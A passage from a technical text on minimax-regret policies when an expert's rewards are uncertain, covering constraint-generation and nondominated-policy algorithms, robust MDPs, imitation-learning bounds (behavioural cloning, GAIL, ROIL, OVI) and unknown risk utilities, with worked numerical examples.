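
Maximin and worst-case loss differ most when each reward has its own separate range. A maximin adversary then sets every reward to the bottom of its range, whatever the planner does. An adversary who wants a large loss raises the rewards that the alternative policy collects more often than the planner's policy does, and lowers the rest. The adversary's best choice of rewards therefore depends on the alternative policy, which in turn depends on the rewards.

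Demonstrations also produce a polytope, once the observer limits the size of rewards. Requiring the expert to be within a slack *t* of optimal seems to need one inequality for every policy, but a much shorter list is enough. Give each state of the expert's task an unknown number v(s), and require for every action that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to *s′*. The average of v(s) over the starting states is then at least the best attainable value. One more inequality, which requires the expert's value to be at least this average minus *t*, completes the description.

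### Hard cases and easy ones

Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, proved that finding the minimax-loss policy is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. But NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and Xu and Mannor also proposed efficient algorithms for favourable ones.

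The policy is easy to compute when the feasible set has few corners. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so the observer can find the best attainable value at each corner and then solve one linear program with one loss constraint per corner. The commuter example has two candidate reward functions, so it needs only two such constraints. However, the number of corners can grow quickly with the number of rewards. If each of 50 rewards has its own range, the set has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about a quadrillion.

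Route planning is also easy if chance plays no part and each stretch of road has its own range of rewards, from *lo* to *hi*. Suppose the observer uses a stretch with probability *p*. If the adversary's route includes it, the most damaging reward is *hi*, which adds (1 − p) × hi to the loss. If not, the most damaging reward is *lo*, which adds −p × lo. Including the stretch therefore changes the loss by (1 − p) × hi + p × lo. Any route planner can find the adversary's best route by using these amounts as the rewards.

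This shortcut fails when constraints link the rewards of different stretches. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) proves that, with general convex constraints on the costs, finding a policy's largest expected loss is NP-hard even for problems that are easy when the costs are known. The shortcut also fails if a policy can reach a stretch with a probability between 0 and 1, because it works only when the adversary's route either includes the stretch or doesn't.

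### Adding constraints until two values meet

Regan and Boutilier avoid listing every corner by adding constraints only when they are needed. Their method keeps a list of the adversary's answers, each consisting of a reward function rᵢ and its best attainable value V(rᵢ), and repeats three steps:

1. **Solve the master problem.** Find the occupancy measure *d* and the number δ that make δ as small as possible, subject to V(rᵢ) − Σ d(s, a) × rᵢ(s, a) ≤ δ for every answer on the list. This is a linear program.
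2. **Solve the adversary's problem.** Find the feasible reward function under which the policy from step 1 loses the most.
3. **Compare the two values.** If they are equal, stop. Otherwise, add the adversary's answer to the list and return to step 1.

The master problem includes only the reward functions already on the list, so its value is never above the guaranteed loss W*. The adversary's value is the policy's true worst-case loss, which is never below W*, so when the two values are equal, both are W*.

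The drinks example, with juice at most 0.4 better than coffee, takes three rounds. Again, *p* is the probability of serving coffee. The list is empty at first, so the observer can start with any policy and chooses coffee.

| Round | Policy | Master's value | Adversary's answer | True worst-case loss | Constraint to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coffee | 0 | Juice is 0.4 better | 0.4 | 0.4p ≤ δ |
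| 2 | Juice | 0 | Coffee is 1 better | 1 | 1 − p ≤ δ |
| 3 | Coffee with probability 5/7 | 2/7 | Either of the above | 2/7 | None |

After the first round, the only constraint is 0.4*p* ≤ δ, and the observer can bring δ down to 0 by never serving coffee. The adversary's second answer adds a constraint that gives this policy a high loss. The third master problem balances the two constraints at *p* = 5/7, where the adversary can't find a loss above 2/7. An observer who had to stop after the second round should have gone back to always serving coffee, whose worst-case loss of 0.4 was the lowest so far.

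Step 2 takes the longest. When it is written with occupancy measures, it multiplies two unknowns, the reward function and the adversary's policy, so it is not a linear program. Regan and Boutilier use a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. Each state-action pair has a variable that equals 1 if the adversary's policy takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise, and each state has exactly one chosen action. The program limits the value of a state to at most the value of its chosen action, and it loosens the limits for the other actions so far that they have no effect. It can then search over rewards and policies together.

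In 2009 this was practical only for small problems. On Regan and Boutilier's small random decision processes, the gap between the two values shrank quickly in the early rounds, but the running time grew faster than the number of states, almost entirely because of the integer variables.

They also tried letting those variables take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the adversary's problem into a linear program. This program overstates how well the adversary can do, but the reward function in its solution is still feasible, so they calculated the best policy for that reward function separately. The resulting estimate of the guaranteed loss was off by well under 10% on average, and the error in a policy's largest loss did not grow with the number of states. In a problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, with 90 states and ten actions, each calculation took less than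 three seconds.

However, an adversary that may miss the worst reward function gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so an observer can't promise the expert that the loss will stay below that bound. Solving the exact adversary's problem once, for the final policy, would give a valid upper bound.

### Why the steps cannot be separated

Working backwards from the last decision is far quicker than solving the whole problem at once, but Regan and Boutilier rejected it for computing worst-case loss because it would let the adversary choose new rewards at every step.

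Suppose the tea has run out for two days, and coffee and juice can each be worth anything from 0 to 1. The expert's tastes are the same on both days. If the observer serves coffee twice, the loss can be 2. If the observer serves coffee on the first day and juice on the second, at least one of the choices is optimal, so the loss is at most 1. A step-by-step adversary could make juice better on the first day and coffee better on the second, so the loss for this plan could also be 2. The calculation would then miss the benefit of hedging because it lets the expert's tastes change overnight.

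The loss can be split between steps when the reward function and the transition probabilities are fixed. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, write it as the expected sum, over a run, of how far each action falls short of the best one. A problem arises when the adversary can use a different model in each term of the sum. One of their approximations therefore plans several steps at a time, which gives the adversary fewer chances to switch models.

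### Listing the policies that could be best

The adversary's alternative policy is always optimal under the reward function that the adversary picks. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, use this fact to replace the mixed-integer program. They call a policy nondominated if it is optimal under at least one feasible reward function. Given a list of all such policies, the observer can solve a small linear program for each one to find the reward function under which the planner's policy has the greatest loss relative to it. The largest of these losses is the adversary's answer.

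On random problems with three to seven states, this took about a tenth as long as the mixed-integer method. It was also much faster than Xu and Mannor's single large linear program, which took more than 100 seconds once there were over 1,000 nondominated policies.

To build the list, Regan and Boutilier start with the best policy for an arbitrary feasible reward function. They then change the action that a policy on the list takes in one state, and look for a feasible reward function under which the changed policy does better than every policy on the list. If they find one, they add the best policy for that reward function. They prove that the list is complete when no such change leads to a new policy. Building the list takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and the length of the list, so the minimax-loss policy is easy to compute when few policies are nondominated.

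The length of the list depends mainly on how many separate numbers the reward function contains. The table gives averages for problems with 64 states.

| Numbers in the reward function | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered much less. For a reward function that depended on two features, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average number of policies only from about 3 to 11. The computation is therefore easier for observers who can describe an expert's preferences with a few weights, as in the highway-driving example, than for those who allow a separate reward for every state and action.

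Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, found a faster way to build the list. Each nondominated policy is optimal in one region of the feasible set, and together the regions cover the set. Their algorithm crosses each border of a region to find the policy that is optimal on the other side. Its running time is proportional to the number of nondominated policies. In their experiments it was orders of magnitude faster, though the list it produces is just as long.

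A partial list is often good enough. Let ε be the most by which the best policy on the partial list can fall short of the best policy overall, under any feasible reward function. Using the partial list then understates each policy's worst-case loss by at most ε. Regan and Boutilier conclude that the policy they compute has a worst-case loss within 2ε of the smallest possible. In fact it is within ε, because the computed policy's loss measured against the partial list is no larger than that of the true minimax-loss policy, and its actual worst-case loss is at most ε larger than its measured loss. In problems with 256 states, the guaranteed loss calculated with a list of 500 policies was within 2% of its correct value. Building the list took less than two hours, after which each calculation took under half a second.

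That first method for building partial lists gave no limit on ε. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, supplied one by checking the error at the corners of each policy's region, where the error must be largest. They tested the method on a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands, while a caregiver answers questions about the rewards. The program could start with less than 5% of the nondominated policies. With this list fixed, the upper limit on the loss stopped falling at about 18% of its initial level. When the program dropped policies that were no longer relevant and added new ones during the pauses between answers, the limit reached zero after about 60 questions.

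### Training against an adversary

Lists and mixed-integer programs are impractical for tasks such as controlling a simulated robot, where states and actions are continuous. Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, replace exact optimisation with neural networks. Their method trains a protagonist policy, which the observer will eventually use, and an antagonist policy, which stands in for the best alternative. It repeats these steps:

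1. Collect runs from both policies.
2. Train the antagonist to earn more under the current reward function.
3. Train the protagonist on the same reward function, using runs from both policies.
4. Adjust the reward function to widen the antagonist's lead, with a penalty if the expert's demonstrations score too poorly under it.

The penalty keeps the reward function roughly within the feasible set, with some slack. The right amount of slack is unknown in practice, so Zhou and Li (2024) recommend starting with a small amount and adjusting it based on the results.

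Their theory concerns tasks that a policy either accomplishes or fails. A reward function is aligned with the task if its highest-scoring policies succeed and its lowest-scoring ones fail, with a gap between the two groups. Suppose the scores within each group vary by less than the smallest such gap. Suppose also that some policy succeeds under every aligned reward function in the set and loses less than the gap under every other one. This policy's worst-case loss is below the gap, so the minimax-loss policy's must be too. A policy in the failing group would lose at least the gap under an aligned reward function, so the minimax-loss policy is not in that group. (It could still have a score between the two groups, and Zhou and Li need a stronger condition to guarantee success.)

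They illustrate this with a task that requires reaching each of two states with probability at least one half. To succeed, a policy must take a certain action at the start with probability between 0.5 and about 0.7. A standard method that infers a single reward function produces a policy that always takes that action, so it fails. The minimax-loss policy succeeds if the feasible set is wide enough.

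In experiments with PAGAR, an agent learned to cross small mazes while seeing only the area in front of it. PAGAR builds on methods that reward a policy for behaviour that a classifier can't tell apart from the expert's. With ten demonstrations, and in some tests with only one, it needed less practice than those methods to reach high scores. It also did better when the agent had to cross mazes laid out differently from the one in the demonstrations. In a simulated running task, it matched the older methods in half as many training rounds.

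These results show that the method can learn good policies, but they don't measure worst-case loss. If the antagonist performs worse than the best alternative, training underestimates the loss. PAGAR also trains against only the current reward function, whereas Regan and Boutilier's master problem keeps every earlier answer. In the drinks example, an observer who responded only to the latest answer would switch between coffee and juice forever. Small updates make these swings smaller but don't ensure that training settles on the right mix.

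The theory also requires a feasible set that isn't too wide. No policy can do well under both a reward function and its negative, so the conditions for success cannot hold if the set contains both.

### Recent results on uncertain dynamics

Much of the current work on robust planning concerns uncertain dynamics, where the planner doesn't know the transition probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), an introduction to the field, concentrates on this case and treats uncertain rewards as a related model. Its main simplifying assumption is rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose the transition probabilities in each state independently of those in other states. Under this assumption, planners can efficiently compute the policy with the best worst-case return.

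Rectangularity doesn't do the same for losses. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising the largest loss remains NP-hard under rectangularity, even if each uncertain transition has only two possible destinations. This result doesn't follow from Xu and Mannor's theorem, which is about unknown rewards, and it doesn't show that every problem with uncertain utilities is hard. When the dynamics are known, each policy has a single occupancy measure and the planner's half of the problem stays linear, whereas under unknown dynamics the same policy has a different occupancy measure for each possible model.

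*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers a planner who prepares a few policies in advance and picks one after learning which model is correct. For instance, a rescue team might train for two plans and choose between them after inspecting the site. The models come from a finite list and can differ in rewards, dynamics or both.

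Finding a policy with the smallest worst-case loss is NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic and depend only on the current state. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. Each state stands for a true-or-false variable, the action taken there sets its value, and each model represents one condition of the puzzle. A policy with zero loss under every model exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The proof concerns uncertain dynamics, since the models share the same rewards and differ only in their transitions. When the dynamics are known and the reward is one of a finite list of functions, a single linear program can find a randomised policy with the smallest worst-case loss.

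Lutz and colleagues' exact algorithm searches over ways to group the models and over the policy for each group, and discards any branch that can't improve on the best solution so far. With a single policy and a limit of five minutes, it proved its answer optimal on 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 for an earlier mixed-integer method. Adding a second policy always gave the largest reduction in loss, and eliminated the loss in two of the test problems.

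An observer of an expert could benefit in the same way, but only if the observer learns the expert's preferences before acting. For example, someone who has both coffee and juice ready and can ask which the expert would like does not need to toss a coin to choose between them.

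## Copying the expert as a safe choice

To find a minimax-loss policy, an observer needs a set of feasible utilities, limits on those utilities and often a lot of computation. Copying the expert requires much less information and computation. A close copy does about as well as the expert whatever the expert wants, so the observer doesn't have to work out which utilities are feasible.

### Splitting the loss in two

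Subtracting and adding the expert's value splits a policy's loss under any utility *u* into two parts:

max u(π′) − u(π) = [max u(π′) − u(πₑ)] + [u(πₑ) − u(π)].

The first bracket is the expert's own loss, which the learner can't affect, and the second is the imitation gap. If the gap is at most ε under every utility, including the expert's real one, the learner loses at most ε more than the expert does. For example, if the expert is within 0.1 of the best policy and the largest gap is 0.05, the learner loses at most 0.15. If the learner exactly copies an optimal expert, both brackets are zero, which is the zero-loss result for an unchanged task.

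If the observer has misjudged the expert, the bound on the gap still holds, but the guaranteed loss may not, because the feasible set may leave out the real utility. A policy that copies the expert still does as well as the expert, but it also repeats the expert's faults, such as reckless driving.

### The worst gap as a distance

For a reward function r, the gap is the sum of r(s, a) × [dₑ(s, a) − d(s, a)] over all states and actions, where dₑ and d are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, an adversary makes the gap largest by setting the reward to 1 wherever the expert goes more often than the learner, and to −1 wherever the learner goes more often.

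| Action | Expert's occupancy | Learner's occupancy | Worst reward | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | Any | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 |

The worst gap is therefore the summed absolute difference between the two occupancy measures, here 0.2. If the occupancies are proportions from a discounted process, dividing this by 1 − γ gives the worst gap in total reward. With γ = 0.99, the gap is up to 20, when total reward can range from −100 to 100.

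Often the observer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most one. The gap between expert and learner is then largest when all the weight is on the feature where they differ most, so the worst gap is the largest difference in any feature's expected total. If a learner matches an expert driver's expected total for collisions but differs by 0.05 for time off the road and by 0.2 for speed, the worst gap is 0.2.

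*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general definition, in which any set of reward functions that contains the negative of each member produces a distance of this kind. Limiting the set to rewards that change smoothly between similar states, for instance, gives the Wasserstein distance from statistics. Because the adversary can always reverse a reward, the worst gap is never below zero. An exact copy of the expert has a gap of zero, so it is a best choice.

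### Matching features and playing a game

Abbeel and Ng turned this into an algorithm in 2004. Their learner knows the features and how the environment behaves, but not the weights. Starting from any policy, it repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
2. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.

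At the end, the learner mixes the listed policies so that the mixture's feature totals are as close as possible to the expert's. The procedure resembles Regan and Boutilier's method of adding constraints, with the expert as the fixed comparison.

The weights the algorithm finds may differ from the expert's. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes them as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from all the learner's attempts so far, while the learner searches for a policy that will be classified as the expert's. If the real reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the error.

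A learner who matches the expert's features also reproduces the expert's faults. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) removed this limitation for observers who know which features are good and which are bad. Their method defines every feature so that more of it is better, which makes all the weights non-negative, and finds the policy that maximises the learner's smallest lead over the expert. This maximised lead is at least zero, because the learner can always copy the expert, and it is positive if some policy beats the expert on every feature.

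Their algorithm keeps a weight for each feature. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert. The final policy is to pick one round at random and follow that round's policy throughout. They tested the algorithm on a simulated car on a three-lane road, with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road.

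| Expert | Expert's driving | Abbeel and Ng's method | Syed and Schapire's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | The same | Fast, 0.5 collisions per second |
| Bad, tries to crash | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second | The same | Medium speed, neither |
| None | – | – | Medium speed, neither |

No policy can be faster than the fast expert, so the learner's guaranteed lead over that expert is still zero, and it does better only if collisions carry some weight. The improvement over the bad expert comes entirely from the assumption that collisions are bad. If a user preferred collisions, the learner's policy would serve them worse than a copy of the expert's. Without an expert, the method reduces to maximin.

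### Training against a classifier

A list of features limits what a learner can match. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) observe that allowing every possible reward produces an exact match of occupancy measures but is intractable in large environments, while restricting rewards to linear combinations of features is tractable but cannot produce an exact match without careful tuning. As a compromise, they train a neural network to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the expert's, and train the policy to make them harder to distinguish. When the network can no longer tell them apart, the occupancy measures match.

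In theory, this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, often with a bonus for keeping the policy random. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) sets out the equivalence with inverse reinforcement learning. A small divergence ensures a small worst gap, although the two are different quantities. If D is the divergence measured with natural logarithms, the summed absolute difference between the occupancy measures is at most √(8D). In the example with three actions, D is about 0.037, so the bound is 0.54, while the actual difference is 0.2.

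Zhao and colleagues tried to outperform the expert by adding rewards for exploring, one of which encourages the learner to enter situations unlike those in the demonstrations. In Atari games and simulated movement tasks, their learner scored higher than the expert with few demonstrations. They acknowledge that such methods may pursue a goal that the demonstrations do not imply. Rewarding exploration helps in a game where exploring tends to raise the score, but the learner is no longer guaranteed to do nearly as well as the expert under every reward.

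### The price of guarding against every utility

Minimising a distance between occupancy measures also protects against rewards that the expert's behaviour rules out. An expert who takes the first of two actions 70% of the time and the second 30% can be optimal only if both actions are equally good. A learner who takes them 30% and 70% of the time therefore loses nothing under any reward that makes the expert optimal, but the distance between the two policies is 0.8. The adversary reaches 0.8 by making the first action worth 1 and the second −1, but an optimal expert would never take the second action under that reward.

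The extra protection has no downside when the learner can copy the expert exactly and the expert is optimal. It becomes a significant drawback when the learner can't copy exactly and must choose which deviations to allow, because the learner then puts effort into differences that don't matter to the expert. It also stops the learner from improving on an imperfect expert. In the two-route example, always copying has three times the worst-case suboptimality of the minimax-loss mix.

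Syed and Schapire recommend that an observer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature reduces the guaranteed improvement over the expert to zero, and the algorithm goes back to mimicking the expert.

### How much data a copy needs

So far the learner has known the expert's occupancies exactly, but in practice it must estimate them from recorded runs. By Syed and Schapire's bound, with 64 features and no other sources of error, about 14,000 runs are enough to keep the shortfall within a tenth of the largest possible total reward with 95% confidence. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many runs, but doubling the number of features adds only about 9%.

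Behavioural cloning learns to predict the expert's action in each state, much as a program learns to label photographs. It does not use the occupancies or need a model of the environment. However, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that a small mistake can take the learner into a state the expert never visited, where it is more likely to make another.

Suppose a learner makes a mistake at one step in 1,000, each step is worth 1, and the first mistake forfeits the reward for that step and all later ones. The learner then loses about 0.055 on average in a run of 10 steps and 4.9 in a run of 100, so making the run ten times longer makes the loss about 90 times larger. Researchers developed interactive methods such as DAgger in response to this roughly quadratic growth. In these methods, the learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in the states the learner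 reached, and the learner trains on the answers. The loss then grows only in proportion to the length of the run, provided that recovering from a single mistake always takes little reward away.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of this apparent advantage came from the way earlier researchers had analysed cloning. They consider a learner that chooses, from N candidate policies, the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the expert never randomises and is among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitation gap after *n* recorded runs is at most

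8R × ln(2N/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, 1,000 runs bring the gap within 14% of R, and 10,000 runs within 1.4%.

The length of the run doesn't appear explicitly in the formula, but it can affect the bound through R. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals the number of steps, and the bound grows in proportion to it. The expert and the learner pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement during a run is the same whether one follows the expert or the learner. Bounding that chance for whole runs avoids counting the same mistake again at every later step. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this bound in general, even by questioning the expert during training.

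These results depend on several conditions. A learner with a separate rule for every step has many more candidate policies, so the quadratic growth returns, and interaction can help again. An expert who randomises is harder to copy, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n. Rounding the actions to a fixed list adds an error that more demonstrations cannot remove, according to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026).

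A learner that knows how the environment behaves may need fewer demonstrations. Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher (2024), in *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions*, compare the published bounds on how many it needs. When the learner stores a separate rule for every state and step, knowing the transition probabilities reduces the bound by a factor of the square root of the run's length, which is ten for a run of 100 steps. In their own method, the learner practises in the environment and matches features, so the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features and not on the number of states.

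Inverse reinforcement learning and cloning are also more closely related than they seem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a version of inverse reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for randomness. In a deterministic environment, fitting a reward this way is equivalent to choosing the reward whose policy makes the recorded actions most probable. For linear rewards, the excess divergence between the expert's runs and the learner's falls as 1/n, while earlier guarantees for such methods fell only as 1/√n.

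### Cloning that fails with unlimited data

Cloning can still fail badly in robotics. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) reports that ordinary cloning, which chooses one action at a time, succeeded in an average of 0.5% of attempts across 51 manipulation tasks. The best of five refinements reached 9.8%.

More data may not fix the failures of copying. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, wrote scripts that move a simulated robot arm in a human-like way, with smooth random paths, varied strategies and occasional mistakes. The scripts can supply unlimited new demonstrations, but on two tasks, policies that chose a new action at every step still failed almost completely. Policies that committed to 25 actions at a time, about half a second of movement, did much better.

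Compounding errors are one possible explanation, since committing to a sequence of actions leaves fewer decisions to get wrong. But Park and Levine cite evidence against it. On human demonstrations, a policy that chooses a new action at every step but looks at a slightly old state can match one that commits to sequences. Another possibility is that human-like movements depend on what came before as well as on the current state. That would violate an assumption behind Foster and colleagues' bound, because no policy that looks only at the current state could then reproduce the expert.

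Park and Levine also found that policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations did slightly worse on one task than policies trained on 10,000 from the same source. Making the network four times larger did not remove the effect, and they have no settled explanation for it. For now, an observer should treat the theoretical number of demonstrations as a guide to the favourable case and test the copy before relying on it.

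### When the task changes

A small imitation gap in the expert's task guarantees little about performance in another task. The commuter's motorway trips include no action at the fork, so there is nothing to copy on a day that starts there. Repeating the expert's actions also fails when the controls change, as on the grids with reversed arrows. Abbeel and Ng point out that even on an ordinary highway, a car can't retrace an expert's path because the traffic is different each time.

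New options affect the other part of the loss, the expert's own. Suppose a tunnel opens that takes 10 minutes and has no traffic lights. A learner who copies the commuter's motorway trips still has an imitation gap of zero, but both now lose more because the motorway is 14 minutes slower than the best route.

New constraints can make the expert a poor benchmark. If the motorway closes, the learner might look for the mix of town roads closest to the commuter's usual 24 minutes and 2 traffic lights. The high street adds 6 minutes and 7 lights, and the river road adds 11 minutes and 4 lights. Taking the high street seven times in eight minimises the larger difference, at about 6.6. But this mix can lose 2.6 compared with the better town road, while the minimax-loss mix can lose at most 1.9. The first mix has the larger worst-case loss because it is chosen to match a route that is no longer available.

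### Robust Offline Imitation Learning

Sometimes the recorded actions are reliable but the frequencies of the recorded states are not. For example, a driving instructor may demonstrate only difficult junctions, or an expert may label separate situations without completing a run. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that matching these frequencies can fail even when the expert demonstrates the right action in every state. In its two-state example, one demonstration in each state wrongly suggests that the expert spends half the time in each, and a learner can match these false frequencies best by sometimes taking the wrong action.

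Their method, Robust Offline Imitation Learning (ROIL), uses only the recorded actions. It considers every policy that takes the recorded action wherever a record exists and does anything at all elsewhere. The expert's policy, if it doesn't randomise, is one of these. The learner then chooses a policy from this set to minimise

max over consistent expert policies πₑ and rewards *r* of [J(πₑ; r) − J(π; r)].

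Each reward is a weighted sum of features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most one. The basic method does not assume the expert is optimal, so its guarantee covers the imitation gap rather than the whole loss.

An adversary who chooses both a reward and an expert policy would usually make this a hard problem, for the same reason that worst-case loss is hard to compute. Here it becomes a linear program:

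1. Describe the consistent policies by their occupancy measures. Being consistent means never taking an unrecorded action in a recorded state, which is a linear condition.
2. For a fixed learner, the gap is again greatest at a corner of the set of weights. With *k* features there are only 2*k* corners, each of which puts a weight of 1 or −1 on a single feature.
3. For each corner, compute the best value that any consistent policy can achieve.
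4. Find the consistent occupancy measure that minimises the largest shortfall from these values.

In effect, the calculation finds the lowest and highest total of each feature among the consistent policies and keeps the learner well inside every range. Suppose the commuter's day starts at the fork, and the records cover only motorway trips. The commuter might then take either branch, so the trip could take 30 to 35 minutes and pass 6 to 9 lights. A learner that takes each branch half the time averages 32.5 minutes and 7.5 lights, and its worst gap is 2.5. An observer who knows that the commuter dislikes both minutes and lights could guarantee a gap of at most 1.9. The basic version of ROIL has the larger gap because it also allows for a commuter who enjoys delays.

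Doko and colleagues represent this geometrically, with one axis for each feature. The consistent policies form a region, and the learner's policy is its Chebyshev centre, which here is a point made up of feature totals, not a reward function. Distance is the largest difference on any one axis, so the centre is the middle of the smallest square box around the region. The choice of distance matters for computation because finding the centre is NP-hard for some other popular distances.

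If the records cover every state, the region shrinks to the expert's policy and the learner recovers it exactly. But one missing state can be enough to prevent this. In another example, the first move leads to either a good state or a bad one, and all the records come from the good state. ROIL has no record of the first move, so it goes each way half the time. A method that matched frequencies would choose the move to the good state, because the expert always ends up there.

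Two extensions of ROIL use more of the evidence. If the recorded frequencies are roughly right, the learner can discard possible expert policies whose feature totals are far from the recorded ones. The worst gap is then at most about twice the error in those totals. The second extension, ROIL-P, brings back a feasible set by discarding rewards under which the expert would be far from optimal, but this test relies on the estimated frequencies that basic ROIL avoids.

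The main experiment used a 40 × 40 grid whose cell colours determined the reward, with up to 10,000 recorded state-action pairs. Results were averaged over ten repetitions. One dataset came from the expert's own runs. In another, the expert supplied actions for states that a random walker visited.

| Method | Records from the expert's runs | States chosen by a random walker |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-programming version of feature matching | Very good, and better with more data | Poor, and not reliably better with more data |
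| ROIL | Good, but cautious with little data | Good, but cautious with little data |
| ROIL-P | Markedly better than ROIL | Markedly better than ROIL |

Adversarial imitation had the same trouble as feature matching with the random walker's states. The improvement from ROIL-P suggests that guarding against implausible rewards hurts performance, which is consistent with the example of the commuter who enjoys delays. But the environment was small and the learner had a model of it. Doko and colleagues leave continuous states and more complex rewards to future work.

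### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

A learner that can question the expert has a simpler remedy for missing states. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such questions also reduce what the learner must be able to represent. Foster and colleagues found little general benefit from interaction, but they assumed that the expert's policy was among the learner's candidates. A small network may be unable to reproduce every choice a larger expert makes, and may be able to represent only the expert's value function, which is the expected total reward after each action if the expert takes over from there.

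| What the learner can represent | Learning from records alone | Learning by questioning the expert |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | Not efficient in general | Not efficient in general |
| The expert's value function | Not efficient in general | Efficient |
| The expert's policy | Efficient | Efficient |

Even when runs last two steps and the learner has only two candidate value functions, the number of recorded runs the learner needs still grows with the number of states. A reward function alone is not enough because it identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them.

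The OVI algorithm learns one step of the run at a time. It uses the policy learned so far to reach the next step and asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches. An adversary then picks the candidate value function that makes the expert's answers look best compared with the learner's choices, and the learner shifts towards actions with high values. After many rounds, the learner averages its policies for that step and moves on to the next.

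In four standard control tasks, Viano and colleagues used an expert network with 64 neurons per layer and trained learners with between 2 and 64 per layer. Cloning and DAgger did well at full size but got worse as the learner got smaller. A version of OVI that used the same policy at every step outperformed both at all sizes.

In a separate artificial task with many equally good policies, OVI matched the expert's return much faster than DAgger, although its behaviour got no closer to the expert's. OVI could ignore differences that did not affect the candidate values, whereas a distance over all rewards would have counted them. OVI's guarantee requires the expert's real value function to be among the candidates, a condition that exact copying does not require.

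## When the expert's attitude to risk is unknown

A copy that matches the expert's expected reward can still serve the expert badly if the expert cares about risk. In this section, the observer knows the reward function, perhaps because the reward is money, but does not know the expert's risk utility. The expert applies this utility to the total reward of a run before taking the expectation.

### A cautious expert and a bold one

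Suppose one policy earns a total of 1 for certain, and another earns 0 or 2 on the toss of a fair coin. Both have an expected reward of 1. Let U be the risk utility, with U(0) = 0 and U(2) = 2, so the coin toss is worth 1 to any expert. The certain total is worth U(1), which might be 1.5 to a cautious expert and 0.5 to a bold one. The coin toss is then 0.5 worse than the certain total for the cautious expert and 0.5 better for the bold one.

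The best action can also depend on the reward already collected. In their paper on learning utilities, Lazzati and Metelli consider a choice between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have no money, but to gamble if they already have €1,000. A square-root risk utility produces this switch if the gamble pays out half the time. Starting from nothing, the certain €50 has a utility of √50, or about 7.1, and the gamble has an expected utility of about 6.1. Starting from €1,000, the values are 32.4 for the certain €50 and 32.8 for the gamble.

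The state and the available actions are the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the current state cannot choose correctly in both. Lazzati and Metelli construct a four-step task in which every such policy falls at least 0.5 short of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 4.

A planner can solve this problem by adding the running total of rewards to the state. The risk utility then becomes an ordinary reward at the end of the run, and standard planning methods work again. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so in practice planners round the rewards.

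### The feasible set of risk utilities

Let G be the total reward of a run. Lazzati and Metelli define

feasible set = { U : E[U(G)] under πₑ = max E[U(G)] under π },

where the maximum runs over all policies π, including those that use the past. They require U to be continuous and strictly increasing. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so a run of H steps earns at most H, and they set U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H.

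Those two fixed values are reference outcomes, so losses under different risk utilities share a clearer unit than losses under different reward functions do.

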